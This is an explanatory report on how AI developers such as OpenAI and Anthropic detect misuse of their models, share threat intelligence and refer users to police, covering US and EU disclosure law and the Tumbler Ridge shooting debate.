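# AI developers as suppliers of threat intelligence to governments

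## What AI developers see of misuse and how it reaches governments

AI developers are companies that build AI models and run them as online services, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Users' messages go to the developer's servers, so the developer can see how people use its model and how some try to misuse it. Hackers ask for help with malicious code, propagandists ask for fake comments, and occasionally someone describes a plan to hurt another person. Developers search for such users and ban them. Increasingly, they also report what they find to police forces, security agencies and other authorities without being asked.

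AI developers report misuse in two ways. In threat sharing, they pass findings about organised actors, such as a hacking group's methods, servers and malware, to authorities or other companies. In a referral, they tell the police or another authority about an individual user whose conversations suggest danger. Threat sharing often doesn't require names, but a referral is of little use without the user's name and may lead to police visiting the user's home.

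### What a developer can see

AI developers hold records of attempted misuse, known as misuse telemetry. These include conversations, account details, payment and network data, and flags from the developers' detection systems. Analysts turn these records into threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking or deceiving others and the methods and infrastructure they use.

In a phishing attack, a criminal sends emails that trick people into giving up a password. The victim sees one finished email. The victim's internet provider carries the traffic, but most of it is encrypted. The email company may notice that one account has just written to ten thousand strangers. The police usually hear about the attack when somebody complains, after the money is gone. If the criminal wrote the email with a chatbot, the chatbot's developer has the request for a draft, the earlier drafts,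 the instruction to sound more like a bank, and the questions about why the fake login page keeps crashing. The developer has these records even if the criminal never sends the email.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) argues that an AI developer can connect activities that look unrelated from anywhere else. People running a deceptive campaign use a social network to post and an email company to send email, but they use a chatbot for several jobs, from fixing code to writing articles. OpenAI found, for example, that whoever was using ChatGPT to write short English comments against a Chinese dissident was also using it to write long Spanish articles against the United States, and that news sites in Latin America then published those articles.

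Some of the most revealing material that AI developers see is users' routine office work. In another group that probably operated from China, OpenAI found a user drafting what looked like an end-of-year performance review, in which the user claimed to have written phishing emails for clients. No victim or social network would have seen that document. Developers also learn from requests that their models refuse. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but OpenAI learned of the plan from the request. The same user had also asked for edits to status reports on a wider set of covert operations.

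Developers see even more of an attack when the model carries it out. Criminals, like many other customers, now use models as agents, which perform long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In most of the operations that Anthropic described in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), AI executed or coordinated the attack, while people picked the targets and looked over the stolen data. The developer's records of such a case document much of the attack, including the commands, the errors, and sometimes the names of organisations that the attacker plans to hit but has not yet attacked.

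A developer sees only what passes through its own service. OpenAI caught a group debugging code for a tool that monitored social media for protests, but the code mostly called a version of Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download and run on their own machine, where nobody collects usage data. OpenAI could not tell whether the group ever used the tool, or where.

The main limit on referrals is that a developer knows very little about a user's life beyond what the user types. A novelist and someone planning a murder may type the same sentence, and the developer does not know whether the user owns a gun or whether the ex-wife in the story is real.

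### The path of a flagged conversation

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, posted on 28 April 2026, gives a fairly full description of how a developer handles a worrying conversation.

Software does the first sorting, since no staff could read everything. OpenAI runs classifiers, which score conversations for signs of a given kind of misuse. It also uses reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. These tools analyze both what users write and how they behave.

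When the software flags a conversation or an account, a trained employee reviews the flagged passage, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says this step is needed because software can detect a worrying signal without identifying the intent behind it. A user who asked how a poisoning in a detective novel would work, for example, should be cleared at this stage. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, lower its priority because the risk is low, find that the user broke the rules, or escalate the case for closer examination.

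If a user has committed what OpenAI calls a bannable offence, the company disables the account, may ban the person's other accounts, and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Most cases, including bans for violence, end there, and nobody outside OpenAI hears of them.

In the small number of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and rates the overall risk against structured criteria, with mental health and behavioural experts helping on difficult cases. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it notifies the police. This is OpenAI's referral threshold, the level of risk at which a developer decides to make a referral. OpenAI applies it flexibly and does not require a user to have specified a target, a weapon and a date, because someone planning violence may never mention all three to a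 chatbot.

OpenAI did not include the structured criteria in its post or give figures for how many conversations reach each stage, so outsiders can follow the process but cannot tell how strict each stage is. The last stage also differs from the others because a reviewer deciding whether to refer someone has to predict what a stranger will do next, while a ban requires only a broken rule.

Developers investigate organised actors differently. OpenAI wrote in its October 2025 threat report that it looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. The individual conversations need not be alarming. For example, one state-backed group that OpenAI caught had been translating technical papers. Investigators link accounts through shared features such as working hours, language and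 purpose. An investigation may also start with a lead from another company. OpenAI banned one cluster of accounts, possibly part of a scam in Cambodia, after a lead from Meta.

### Four channels to the authorities

AI developers give the authorities information about users and their misuse through four channels. Public debate often conflates these channels, although they differ in who initiates the disclosure and who receives it.

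**Threat sharing** starts with the developer, which decides what to share and with whom. In a typical case, described in Anthropic (2025), a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to threaten to publish their data unless they paid. The ransom demands sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a new classifier to catch similar activity and sent technical indicators about the attack to "relevant authorities", which it did not name. Security workers would call these indicators of compromise, meaning technical traces, such as a malicious domain or a file signature, that let others recognise the same attacker. Developers can also share indicators with private companies. When OpenAI found web addresses in code that actors with possible links to North Korea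 were debugging, it removed identifying details and submitted the addresses to an online scanning service. Several security vendors can now detect the malware behind them.

A **referral** also starts with the developer, but it goes to the police and concerns one person. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) traces a Florida example through court records. In May 2026 OpenAI alerted the FBI to a user who, over roughly two months, had described an escalating plan to kill his ex-girlfriend and himself. He mentioned weapons he claimed to have bought and explained how he was tracking her movements. The FBI passed the matter to the Palm Beach County sheriff, whose detectives checked the chats against anonymous messages the woman had received and saved, and found matching details. In August the man pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and written threats, among other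 charges, and received eight years of probation.

Referrals can also cross borders. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, described a Brazilian case in which OpenAI again went to the FBI, which forwarded the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police arrested a farmer, accusing him of discussing plans to kill his young son. His lawyer denies his guilt. In both cases, the government of the United States, where OpenAI has its headquarters, learned of the conversations first, even though one of the users lived in Brazil.

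**Mandatory reports of child abuse material** also start with the developer, but US law requires online services to report any child sexual abuse material they find. If a user uploads an illegal photograph and hash-matching recognises it, OpenAI files a report with the CyberTipline, the US channel for such material. The report may contain the image itself and information about the user and the child, according to OpenAI's child safety reporting. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit that runs the CyberTipline, reviews the report and sends it to the police. This is by far the busiest of the four channels, with 126,597 reports from OpenAI in the first half of 2026.

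**Compelled disclosure** is started by an investigator rather than the developer, and the developer hands over user data because a warrant, subpoena or court order requires it. Usually the investigator has a suspect and wants that person's conversations. But Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* highlighted the first known federal warrant that required OpenAI to search by prompt. The investigators knew what someone had typed into ChatGPT and wanted to find out who that person was.

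A disclosure made in response to an emergency police request fits none of the four neatly. The police can send a developer such a request without a court order when they believe a life is in danger. OpenAI's (2026) policy, which took effect on 1 January, allows the company to answer if it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious physical injury. The disclosure is not a referral, because the police asked for it, but the law does not force OpenAI to make it.

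### From a promise to share to a habit of reporting

The first public promise to share information came on 21 July 2023, when seven companies accepted voluntary commitments from the Biden administration, as Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow…* (2023) reported that day. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the seven. The second of the eight commitments, listed in the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The commitment is softly worded and does not mention reporting individual users to the police.

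Nine more companies had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all 16 companies on what they had published about their conduct. The average score was 53%. They also pointed out that there was no mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments. The public had no dependable way to find out how much a company shared with governments.

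On 14 February 2024, OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*. Working with Microsoft, it had identified five groups with ties to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and had closed their accounts. OpenAI presented its exchange of information with other companies as fulfilling the White House commitment. It later described itself as the first AI lab to publish such reports. By October 2025, it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to a count relayed by Gizmodo. Anthropic issued threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. For every case in the latest report, it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

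Referrals to the police became public later. On 26 August 2025 OpenAI posted *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a long statement about users in mental distress. One paragraph disclosed that OpenAI "may refer" a case to the police if its reviewers judged that a user posed an imminent threat of "serious physical harm" to someone else. OpenAI added that it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. Many people first learned from this paragraph that staff might read their chats, and the journalist Noor Al-Sibai reported a wave of anger.

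OpenAI soon came under pressure to report more. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April 2026 to the town of Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, where an attack had killed eight people that February. He apologised for not alerting the police to an account that the company had banned months earlier. Within days, OpenAI described its review process in firmer terms than it had the previous August. It replaced "may refer" with "notify" and "serious physical harm" with "harm", though it now required the risk to be credible as well as imminent. Rijo reported that on 30 October 2026 OpenAI promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

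Governments were learning to ask over the same period. OpenAI publishes counts of the requests it receives, and they have climbed steeply.

| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

The newest figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Non-content requests, typically subpoenas, seek information such as a name, an email address or payment details, while content requests, typically search warrants, seek what the user typed or uploaded and what the model answered. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, non-content and emergency requests nearly tripled and content requests almost doubled. Part of the increase must reflect growth in the number of ChatGPT users, and part presumably reflects detectives learning that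 the chats exist.

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 government requests for non-content data and 62 of 75 requests for content, but only one of ten emergency requests. These counts exclude national security demands, because the US government lets companies report those only in broad bands. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 for the same period. Anthropic counted no non-content, content or emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2025.

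These numbers are still small for a service of ChatGPT's size. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. In the previous six months, it received 794 government requests of all three types, but only 146 of them were for content. Leaving aside national security requests, OpenAI therefore made more referrals in three months than it had received content requests in the previous six.

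Some people think a developer who sees danger in a conversation and keeps quiet is partly to blame for what follows, and they want developers to tell governments more. Others say that people confide in a chatbot much as they would in a diary, so the police should need a court's permission to read such conversations. A middle view would also let the police read them under a narrow rule that the developer has published in advance.

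## Laws that require, permit or restrict disclosure

AI developers decide what to report under laws written mostly for other services. Congress passed the main US privacy statute for stored messages in 1986, with email and rented computer time in mind. A few rules require a report, while others generally forbid disclosure but permit it in listed situations.

### Required reports about users

US federal law clearly requires one kind of report about users. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code, *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), requires an online service to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible" after it gains actual knowledge of it. If such a crime seems to be planned or imminent, the company may report it but doesn't have to. The company also chooses what to include in a report, and may give the user's IP address,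 location and complete conversation. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the CyberTipline, can forward the report to American police and certain foreign forces.

The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended this duty to child sex trafficking and enticement, which means persuading a child into sexual activity. Enticement may leave only text, so a chatbot user who asks for help writing messages to entice a 13-year-old could trigger a mandatory report without uploading a picture. For services with at least 100 million monthly users, the law raised the maximum fine for a first knowing failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000, and the maximum for a repeat failure to $1 million. Companies must also keep the reported material for a year, up from 90 days.

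Section 2258A does not require a company to monitor users or scan their messages, so OpenAI's hash-matching goes beyond its requirements. A company that does not search will rarely have anything to report. A legal duty to search could make the company a state agent, a private party whose search counts as the government's own under US constitutional law.

US federal law places no matching duty on AI developers to report planned violence, even when they read a credible murder plan. Many US states require therapists to take steps to protect someone a patient threatens, and Canadian legislators have taken up the question for AI in Bill C-34.

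The European Union has a broader rule. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act applies when a hosting service becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a past, ongoing or likely crime threatening someone's life or safety. The service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it cannot tell which state that is, it must inform the authorities where it is established, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

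Article 18 sets a lower threshold than OpenAI does, because it requires only a suspicion and does not mention imminence. If Article 18 covers ChatGPT, OpenAI's published policy would leave out some cases that EU law requires the company to report.

Whether Article 18 covers ChatGPT depends on whether ChatGPT counts as hosting, which the Act defines as storing information provided by a user at that user's request. The Act does not mention chatbots. ChatGPT saves past conversations and uploaded files, which closely resembles hosting, and the chats can be private because the definition also covers private cloud storage. However, a user who types a question is asking for an answer, and the developer stores the exchange largely as a by-product. The argument that ChatGPT is hosting seems stronger for a saved chat history than for a temporary chat that the developer soon deletes. A decision that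 ChatGPT's search feature is a search engine under the Act would not settle the question, because Article 18 applies to hosting.

Like the US statute, the Digital Services Act imposes no general duty to monitor. Its preamble adds that the Act gives companies no legal basis for profiling users to find possible criminals.

### Reports about the developer's own incidents

Two newer laws require AI developers to report incidents involving their models, which is different from a duty to report users. One is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models. They must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm such as a death or a lasting breakdown of critical infrastructure.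 The report covers what happened and what the developer might do to fix it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include injury caused by losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. OpenAI has called for SB 53 to be amended to require developers to monitor for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, before models are released.

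One event can still involve both kinds of report. If a user built a nerve agent with a chatbot's help and killed many people, the developer would probably have to send California a report on its model. That report could explain how the safeguards failed without naming the user. The developer would need a separate legal ground to tell the police who the user was.

### The general ban in US law

By default, section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids the services it covers from disclosing the contents of users' communications to anyone, and from giving customer records, such as a name or login history, to a "governmental entity" (U.S. Code, *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*). OpenJurist's *18 USC 2711* limits that term to federal, state and local bodies in the United States, so this part of the ban doesn't stop a company from giving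 a user's name to a foreign police force.

The Act covers electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages, and remote computing services, which provide computer storage or processing to the public. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is either of these.

Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Act protects both what a user types and what the model answers. She notes that courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years, even though visiting a website, like chatting with a model, involves no second person. Some courts have also treated search queries as protected contents. She also points to a federal warrant served on OpenAI, whose supporting affidavit cited the Act, though she admits that the agent may have copied the wording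 from an email case. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots probably count as both kinds of service. *From Prompt to Production*, an article for Colorado lawyers, concludes that the Act probably stops people in civil lawsuits from subpoenaing a developer for chats.

The main argument against coverage is that many developers use chats to improve their models. The Act protects material held by a remote computing service only if the company holds it solely to store or process it for the customer and has no authority to read it to provide other services. In a 2024 murder case involving Snap and Meta, the California Court of Appeal held that companies able to access and use customers' information for their own business fall outside the Act. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has asked the California Supreme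 Court to overrule the decision. Federal courts don't have to follow a state court's reading of a federal law, but other judges could apply the same reasoning to chatbots. A business customer whose contract forbids training on its data might then have more protection than someone using the free version.

If chatbots fall outside the Act, the federal ban on disclosure doesn't apply to them and developers don't need its exceptions. A developer could then refer a user over an old shoplifting confession, limited mainly by its own privacy policy and state law. The same uncertainty affects child abuse reports, because the definitions in *18 USC 2258E* (CustomsMobile) apply the reporting duty to the same two kinds of service. Developers report anyway, and *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the duty as binding on companies that build or host AI. Pervaiz (2026) notes that the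 two definitions also shape foreign intelligence surveillance and international data agreements, so a ruling on chatbots could affect those as well.

### European limits on purpose and necessity

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a developer offers its chatbot to people in the EU. The developer may collect personal data only for stated purposes, must limit itself to what is necessary for those purposes, and may not reuse the data in ways incompatible with them. It also needs one of six legal grounds for each use.

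Three grounds are plausible for a referral. If Article 18 requires the report, the developer is complying with a legal obligation. An American statute wouldn't count, because the obligation has to come from EU or member-state law. If someone's life is in danger, the developer can rely on protecting that person's vital interests. The third ground, the company's own "legitimate interests", is harder to apply. The GDPR's preamble counts reporting a possible crime to the authorities in an individual case as a legitimate interest. But in a 2023 case about Meta's data practices, the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company cannot, in principle, use this ground to share data with police for preventing and prosecuting crime, because that aim is unrelated to its business.

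The two may be consistent if a company can report a crime it happens to discover but needs a specific law before it gathers data for the police. AI developers fall between these two cases. They scan conversations mainly to enforce their own rules, which is a business purpose, and refer only a few users to the police. The business-purpose defence weakens as a developer tunes its classifiers to find people for the police.

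A message about a planned attack may also mention a psychiatric diagnosis, and the GDPR sets stricter conditions for health data. Unless another exception applies, the developer can share the diagnosis to protect someone's life only if the user is physically or legally unable to consent.

Threat sharing is easier to justify because the preamble recognises network security as a legitimate interest, and a list of malicious domains may contain no personal data.

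### What US law permits

Where the Stored Communications Act applies, a developer may disclose a conversation only under one of the Act's exceptions. The table lists the most relevant ones.

| Exception | What triggers it | What may be sent | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | A good-faith belief that danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay | Communications relating to the emergency | US government bodies |
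| Consent | Lawful consent from the user | Whatever the consent covers | Whoever the consent covers |
| Rights or property | A need to protect the company's own rights or property | What that protection requires | No recipient specified |
| Child abuse report | A report under section 2258A | Contents connected with the report | NCMEC |
| Accidental discovery | Contents found inadvertently that appear to concern a crime | Those contents | A law enforcement agency |
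| Foreign order | An order under a certified agreement with the United States | What the order covers | The foreign government |

Most referrals over violence would rely on the emergency exception. OpenAI's policy on urgent police requests uses almost the same wording as the exception. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from September 2026 that fits the exception. A woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun, Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, and she was arrested on a charge of making written threats. The paper leaves open whether the Act covers chatbots and uses the exception only as a benchmark for justified referrals.

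The emergency exception covers danger to "any person", including the user, so this Act did not require OpenAI to leave out self-harm cases. The exception also doesn't require a named victim. But it lets a developer disclose only messages about the emergency, and only to government bodies, not to the person under threat.

Developers' terms and privacy policies typically warn that the company may share data with the authorities. If accepting those terms counts as lawful consent, the consent exception could allow most of the disclosures that the ban would otherwise prevent. But a court may not accept that someone who clicked "agree" two years ago consented to the police reading a conversation about their marriage.

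The exception for protecting the company's own rights or property suits threat sharing better than reports about violent users. A gang that runs its attacks through Claude Code is abusing Anthropic's service, and Anthropic can plausibly argue that exposing the gang protects its business. A user who plans to kill his ex-girlfriend does the developer no comparable harm. The exception for content discovered by accident doesn't fit either kind of disclosure well, because developers run software to look for such conversations.

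### The 2015 law on cyber threats

Companies can also rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets them voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with the federal government and with each other. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025), Congress wanted to improve the government's and companies' shared understanding of threats. An indicator can be a malicious domain or a description of how an attacker gets past a security control. A developer could therefore share a hacker's prompts if they are needed to explain the method. The 2015 Act applies notwithstanding other laws, so it overrides the ban in the Stored Communications Act.

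The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects a company from lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules. When a company shares information with the federal government, it generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system to get this protection, so a direct tip to the FBI may be lawful but not protected in the same way. According to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, the Act also limits how regulators can use the information and preserves legal privilege, so a company doesn't lose the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice by sharing.

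Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove information that it knows to be about a specific person and that is not directly related to the threat. It can use software to do this. In the extortion case that Anthropic reported, for example, an indicator could include the attacker's email address but not patients' details from a stolen hospital file. Because the rule depends on what the company knew at the time, a company that misses a name it didn't recognise as personal information hasn't broken it.

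The 2015 Act concerns threats to computer systems, so it doesn't cover findings about propagandists who write fake comments but don't hack anyone. It also doesn't cover sharing with foreign governments. It is a poor fit for referrals about violence, although federal agencies may use an indicator they have received to respond to a specific threat of death or serious injury.

The Act was in force on 8 December 2026, under a stopgap that runs until 11 December. Congress had enacted it for ten years, and it first lapsed on 30 September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) reports that it was revived on 12 November 2025, lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026, and was then renewed until the end of September. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, reported that a spending bill introduced in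 the House on 8 December would extend the Act again, as part of a package that funds the government until 19 March.

Industry groups want Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay partly to Senator Rand Paul, who says a long renewal must include a provision on speech. A lapse doesn't make threat sharing illegal, but companies lose the Act's legal protection for anything new they share and must rely on older exceptions, which can be enough to stop them from sharing. Some organisations paused their sharing programmes entirely during the 2025 lapse, according to a security executive quoted in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily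 Extended* (Alger, 2026).

### A planned attack in France

Suppose a man in Lyon tells an American company's chatbot that he will stab a former colleague on Friday and describes the entrance he will use. Software flags the conversation, and a reviewer believes him.

US federal law doesn't require the company to do anything. The AI Act and SB 53 don't require a report either, since nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't malfunctioned. But if the chatbot is a hosting service, Article 18 requires the company to inform the French authorities promptly. French criminal law may also apply, because it punishes anyone who knows of a serious crime they could still help prevent and doesn't report it to the authorities. It is uncertain whether prosecutors could charge a foreign company with that offence if the user has not yet begun the crime.

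Under the emergency exception, the company may send the relevant messages to the FBI, which can pass them to France. OpenAI referred the Brazilian farmer this way. The company may also give the user's name and IP address directly to the French police, because the US ban on disclosing records covers only disclosures to American government bodies. The GDPR's vital-interests ground supports a disclosure to save the colleague's life, but sending a European user's data to an American agency must also satisfy the GDPR's rules on transfers abroad. The company may not send the user's whole chat history, because that would exceed both US and EU limits. It also may not forward his messages to the colleague unless another exception applies.

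Sending the messages straight to the French police is harder. Article 18 calls for all relevant information, but the emergency exception allows disclosure only to American bodies. Even a summary would be a problem, because the US Act defines "contents" to include any information about a message's meaning. In 2018 findings printed in the U.S. Code, Congress warned that foreign orders could require disclosures that American law forbids, and it created an exception for such orders. That exception doesn't apply here, because the company is acting before it receives one. The company could argue that the man consented through the terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic also serve European users through Irish subsidiaries, which might be able to argue that the American ban doesn't bind them. Neither argument is certain to succeed.

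The conflict is worse if the reviewer thinks the man may be writing a crime story. A suspicion is enough to trigger Article 18, but the emergency exception requires a good-faith belief that the danger is real and urgent, so the company could no longer go through the FBI either. If both laws cover chatbots and no other exception applies, the company could tell the French police who the man is, but not what he wrote.

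## The case for telling governments more

The best-known argument for telling governments more concerns a school shooting in Canada and supports more referrals. Another concerns hackers and propagandists who spread their work across several AI services, and supports more threat sharing. Someone can accept either argument and reject the other.

### The account that OpenAI banned

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, in northern British Columbia. She had described scenarios involving gun violence. Employees reviewed the account to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

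About a dozen OpenAI employees reportedly looked at the case, and some wanted to call the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the American law firm Edelson PC, attributes this account to the Wall Street Journal. Edelson has a stake in the matter because it wrote the page to find clients among the victims' families and is paid only if it wins them money.

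On 10 February 2026, eight months after the ban, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, killed five students and an educational assistant, and shot herself, according to The Canadian Press's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that police said she also injured about 25 people.

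After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. The company had a system for catching banned users who come back, but it had missed her.

OpenAI explained itself in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, two days after meeting four federal ministers. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that the account fell below OpenAI's referral threshold in June 2025 because the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in it. Under its newer, more flexible criteria, OpenAI would refer the same account "if it were discovered today". The company also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

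That concession supports the case for more referrals, because OpenAI itself now thinks the police should be told about such an account. O'Leary also wrote in the letter that OpenAI had started refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that the company was already loosening its threshold before the attack. She did not mention reviewing accounts that it had banned under the old threshold.

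### Whether a call would have helped

British Columbia's government, which is suing OpenAI, argues in its court filing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, added that the shooter's chat was "so alarming that it triggered an internal review".

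The strongest version of this argument is based on how little a developer knows about its users' lives. The police could have found out whether Van Rootselaar had access to a gun and whether her family was worried about her. On this view, a reviewer who can't tell how dangerous someone is should pass the case to people who can check, and a developer that sets a high threshold for reporting wrongly treats missing information as reassurance.

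But the same reasoning would have developers report to the police many people who are only writing stories or venting. According to Edelson, OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers showed up unannounced. That harm is much less serious than eight deaths, but it would affect many more people.

It's also unclear what the RCMP would have done. Eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and officers who visited in June might have found nothing that justified an arrest or a search. A visit could still have led to a check for weapons or help for a troubled teenager. The province's claim that a call "could have" prevented the deaths is therefore plausible, but to win a negligence case it would normally have to show that a call probably would have prevented them.

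### From therapists to chatbots

No US statute required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar, so an American duty to do so would have to come from the common law, which judges develop case by case. The leading precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who found him rational and released him when he promised to avoid her. He then killed her, and her parents sued.

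The court held that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger to a reasonably identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Under California's current statute, a therapist meets this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the potential victim and the police.

Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, argues for a similar but limited duty on AI companies. Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, relies on roughly these premises:

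1. Someone who has special knowledge of the danger a person poses, and a particular responsibility for that person, should protect the likely victims.
2. An AI company can have such knowledge, most clearly when its classifiers flag a conversation and its staff read it.
3. The company can do something about the danger, such as restricting the account or alerting the authorities.
4. The company owes its users less confidentiality than a therapist owes a patient, so it has less reason to stay silent.

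OpenAI denies having any such responsibility for its users, and told the court that it does not have the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). American law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers from a third person, and *Tarasoff* is an exception based on the relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist takes on a particular patient and tries to treat them, while most ChatGPT users have only clicked through the terms of service.

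Lior's supporters can answer that the relationship mattered in *Tarasoff* because it gave the therapist knowledge of the patient and some influence over him. A developer may have an exact transcript, and it can cut off its service at once. However, it can't commit anyone to hospital, and Van Rootselaar opened another account. The relationship looks closer to a therapist's when someone confides in a chatbot for months than when someone uses it to fix spreadsheets, so a court could recognise a duty towards the victims of some users but not others.

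The claim that the company knows about the danger is strongest when a person has read the flagged messages, which is why Lior calls the Tumbler Ridge case "relatively straightforward". But knowing what someone wrote is different from knowing what they will do. Lior concedes that even trained psychotherapists have trouble predicting violence, and a reviewer at OpenAI has never met the user. The outside experts who now advise OpenAI on difficult cases help with this problem but don't solve it. The province would reply that OpenAI's reviewers had already made a judgement, because it alleges that they recommended a referral and that management refused.

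*Tarasoff* also involved a named victim. Lior notes that many chatbot conversations contain no identifiable target, and that later courts have disagreed about whether foreseeable harm is enough or whether the danger must be more specific to the victim. The case of the Florida man who told ChatGPT how he planned to kill his ex-girlfriend fits *Tarasoff* well, but the precedent is a poor fit when a user talks about shooting people in general, because the company then has nobody to warn except the police.

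*Tarasoff* made therapists break a promise of secrecy that both their ethics and the law of evidence protect. Lior argues that if a serious threat can override that promise, it should more easily override the weaker privacy of a chatbot conversation. But Lior admits that critics often call this weak privacy a failure of the law to keep up with technology. If they are right, courts and legislatures should fix the failure before basing a reporting duty on it.

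Federal law may also block part of such a duty. If the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, its emergency exception lets OpenAI disclose messages only when it believes the danger is urgent. A state court that required companies to report less urgent threats would then be requiring disclosures that federal law forbids. On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, the federal judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases, found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She was deciding only whether to keep documents sealed, so whether the Act covers ChatGPT remains an open question.

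The difference in scale is harder to address. A therapist sees a limited number of patients, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and many people write about violence without meaning it. Even a careful system would flag a lot of harmless people, though how many depends on its error rate. Lior responds by confining the duty to conversations that automated systems have flagged, so that a company wouldn't be liable for every message on its servers. She recognises this could tempt companies to stop monitoring conversations, but expects courts to reject wilful blindness as a defence.

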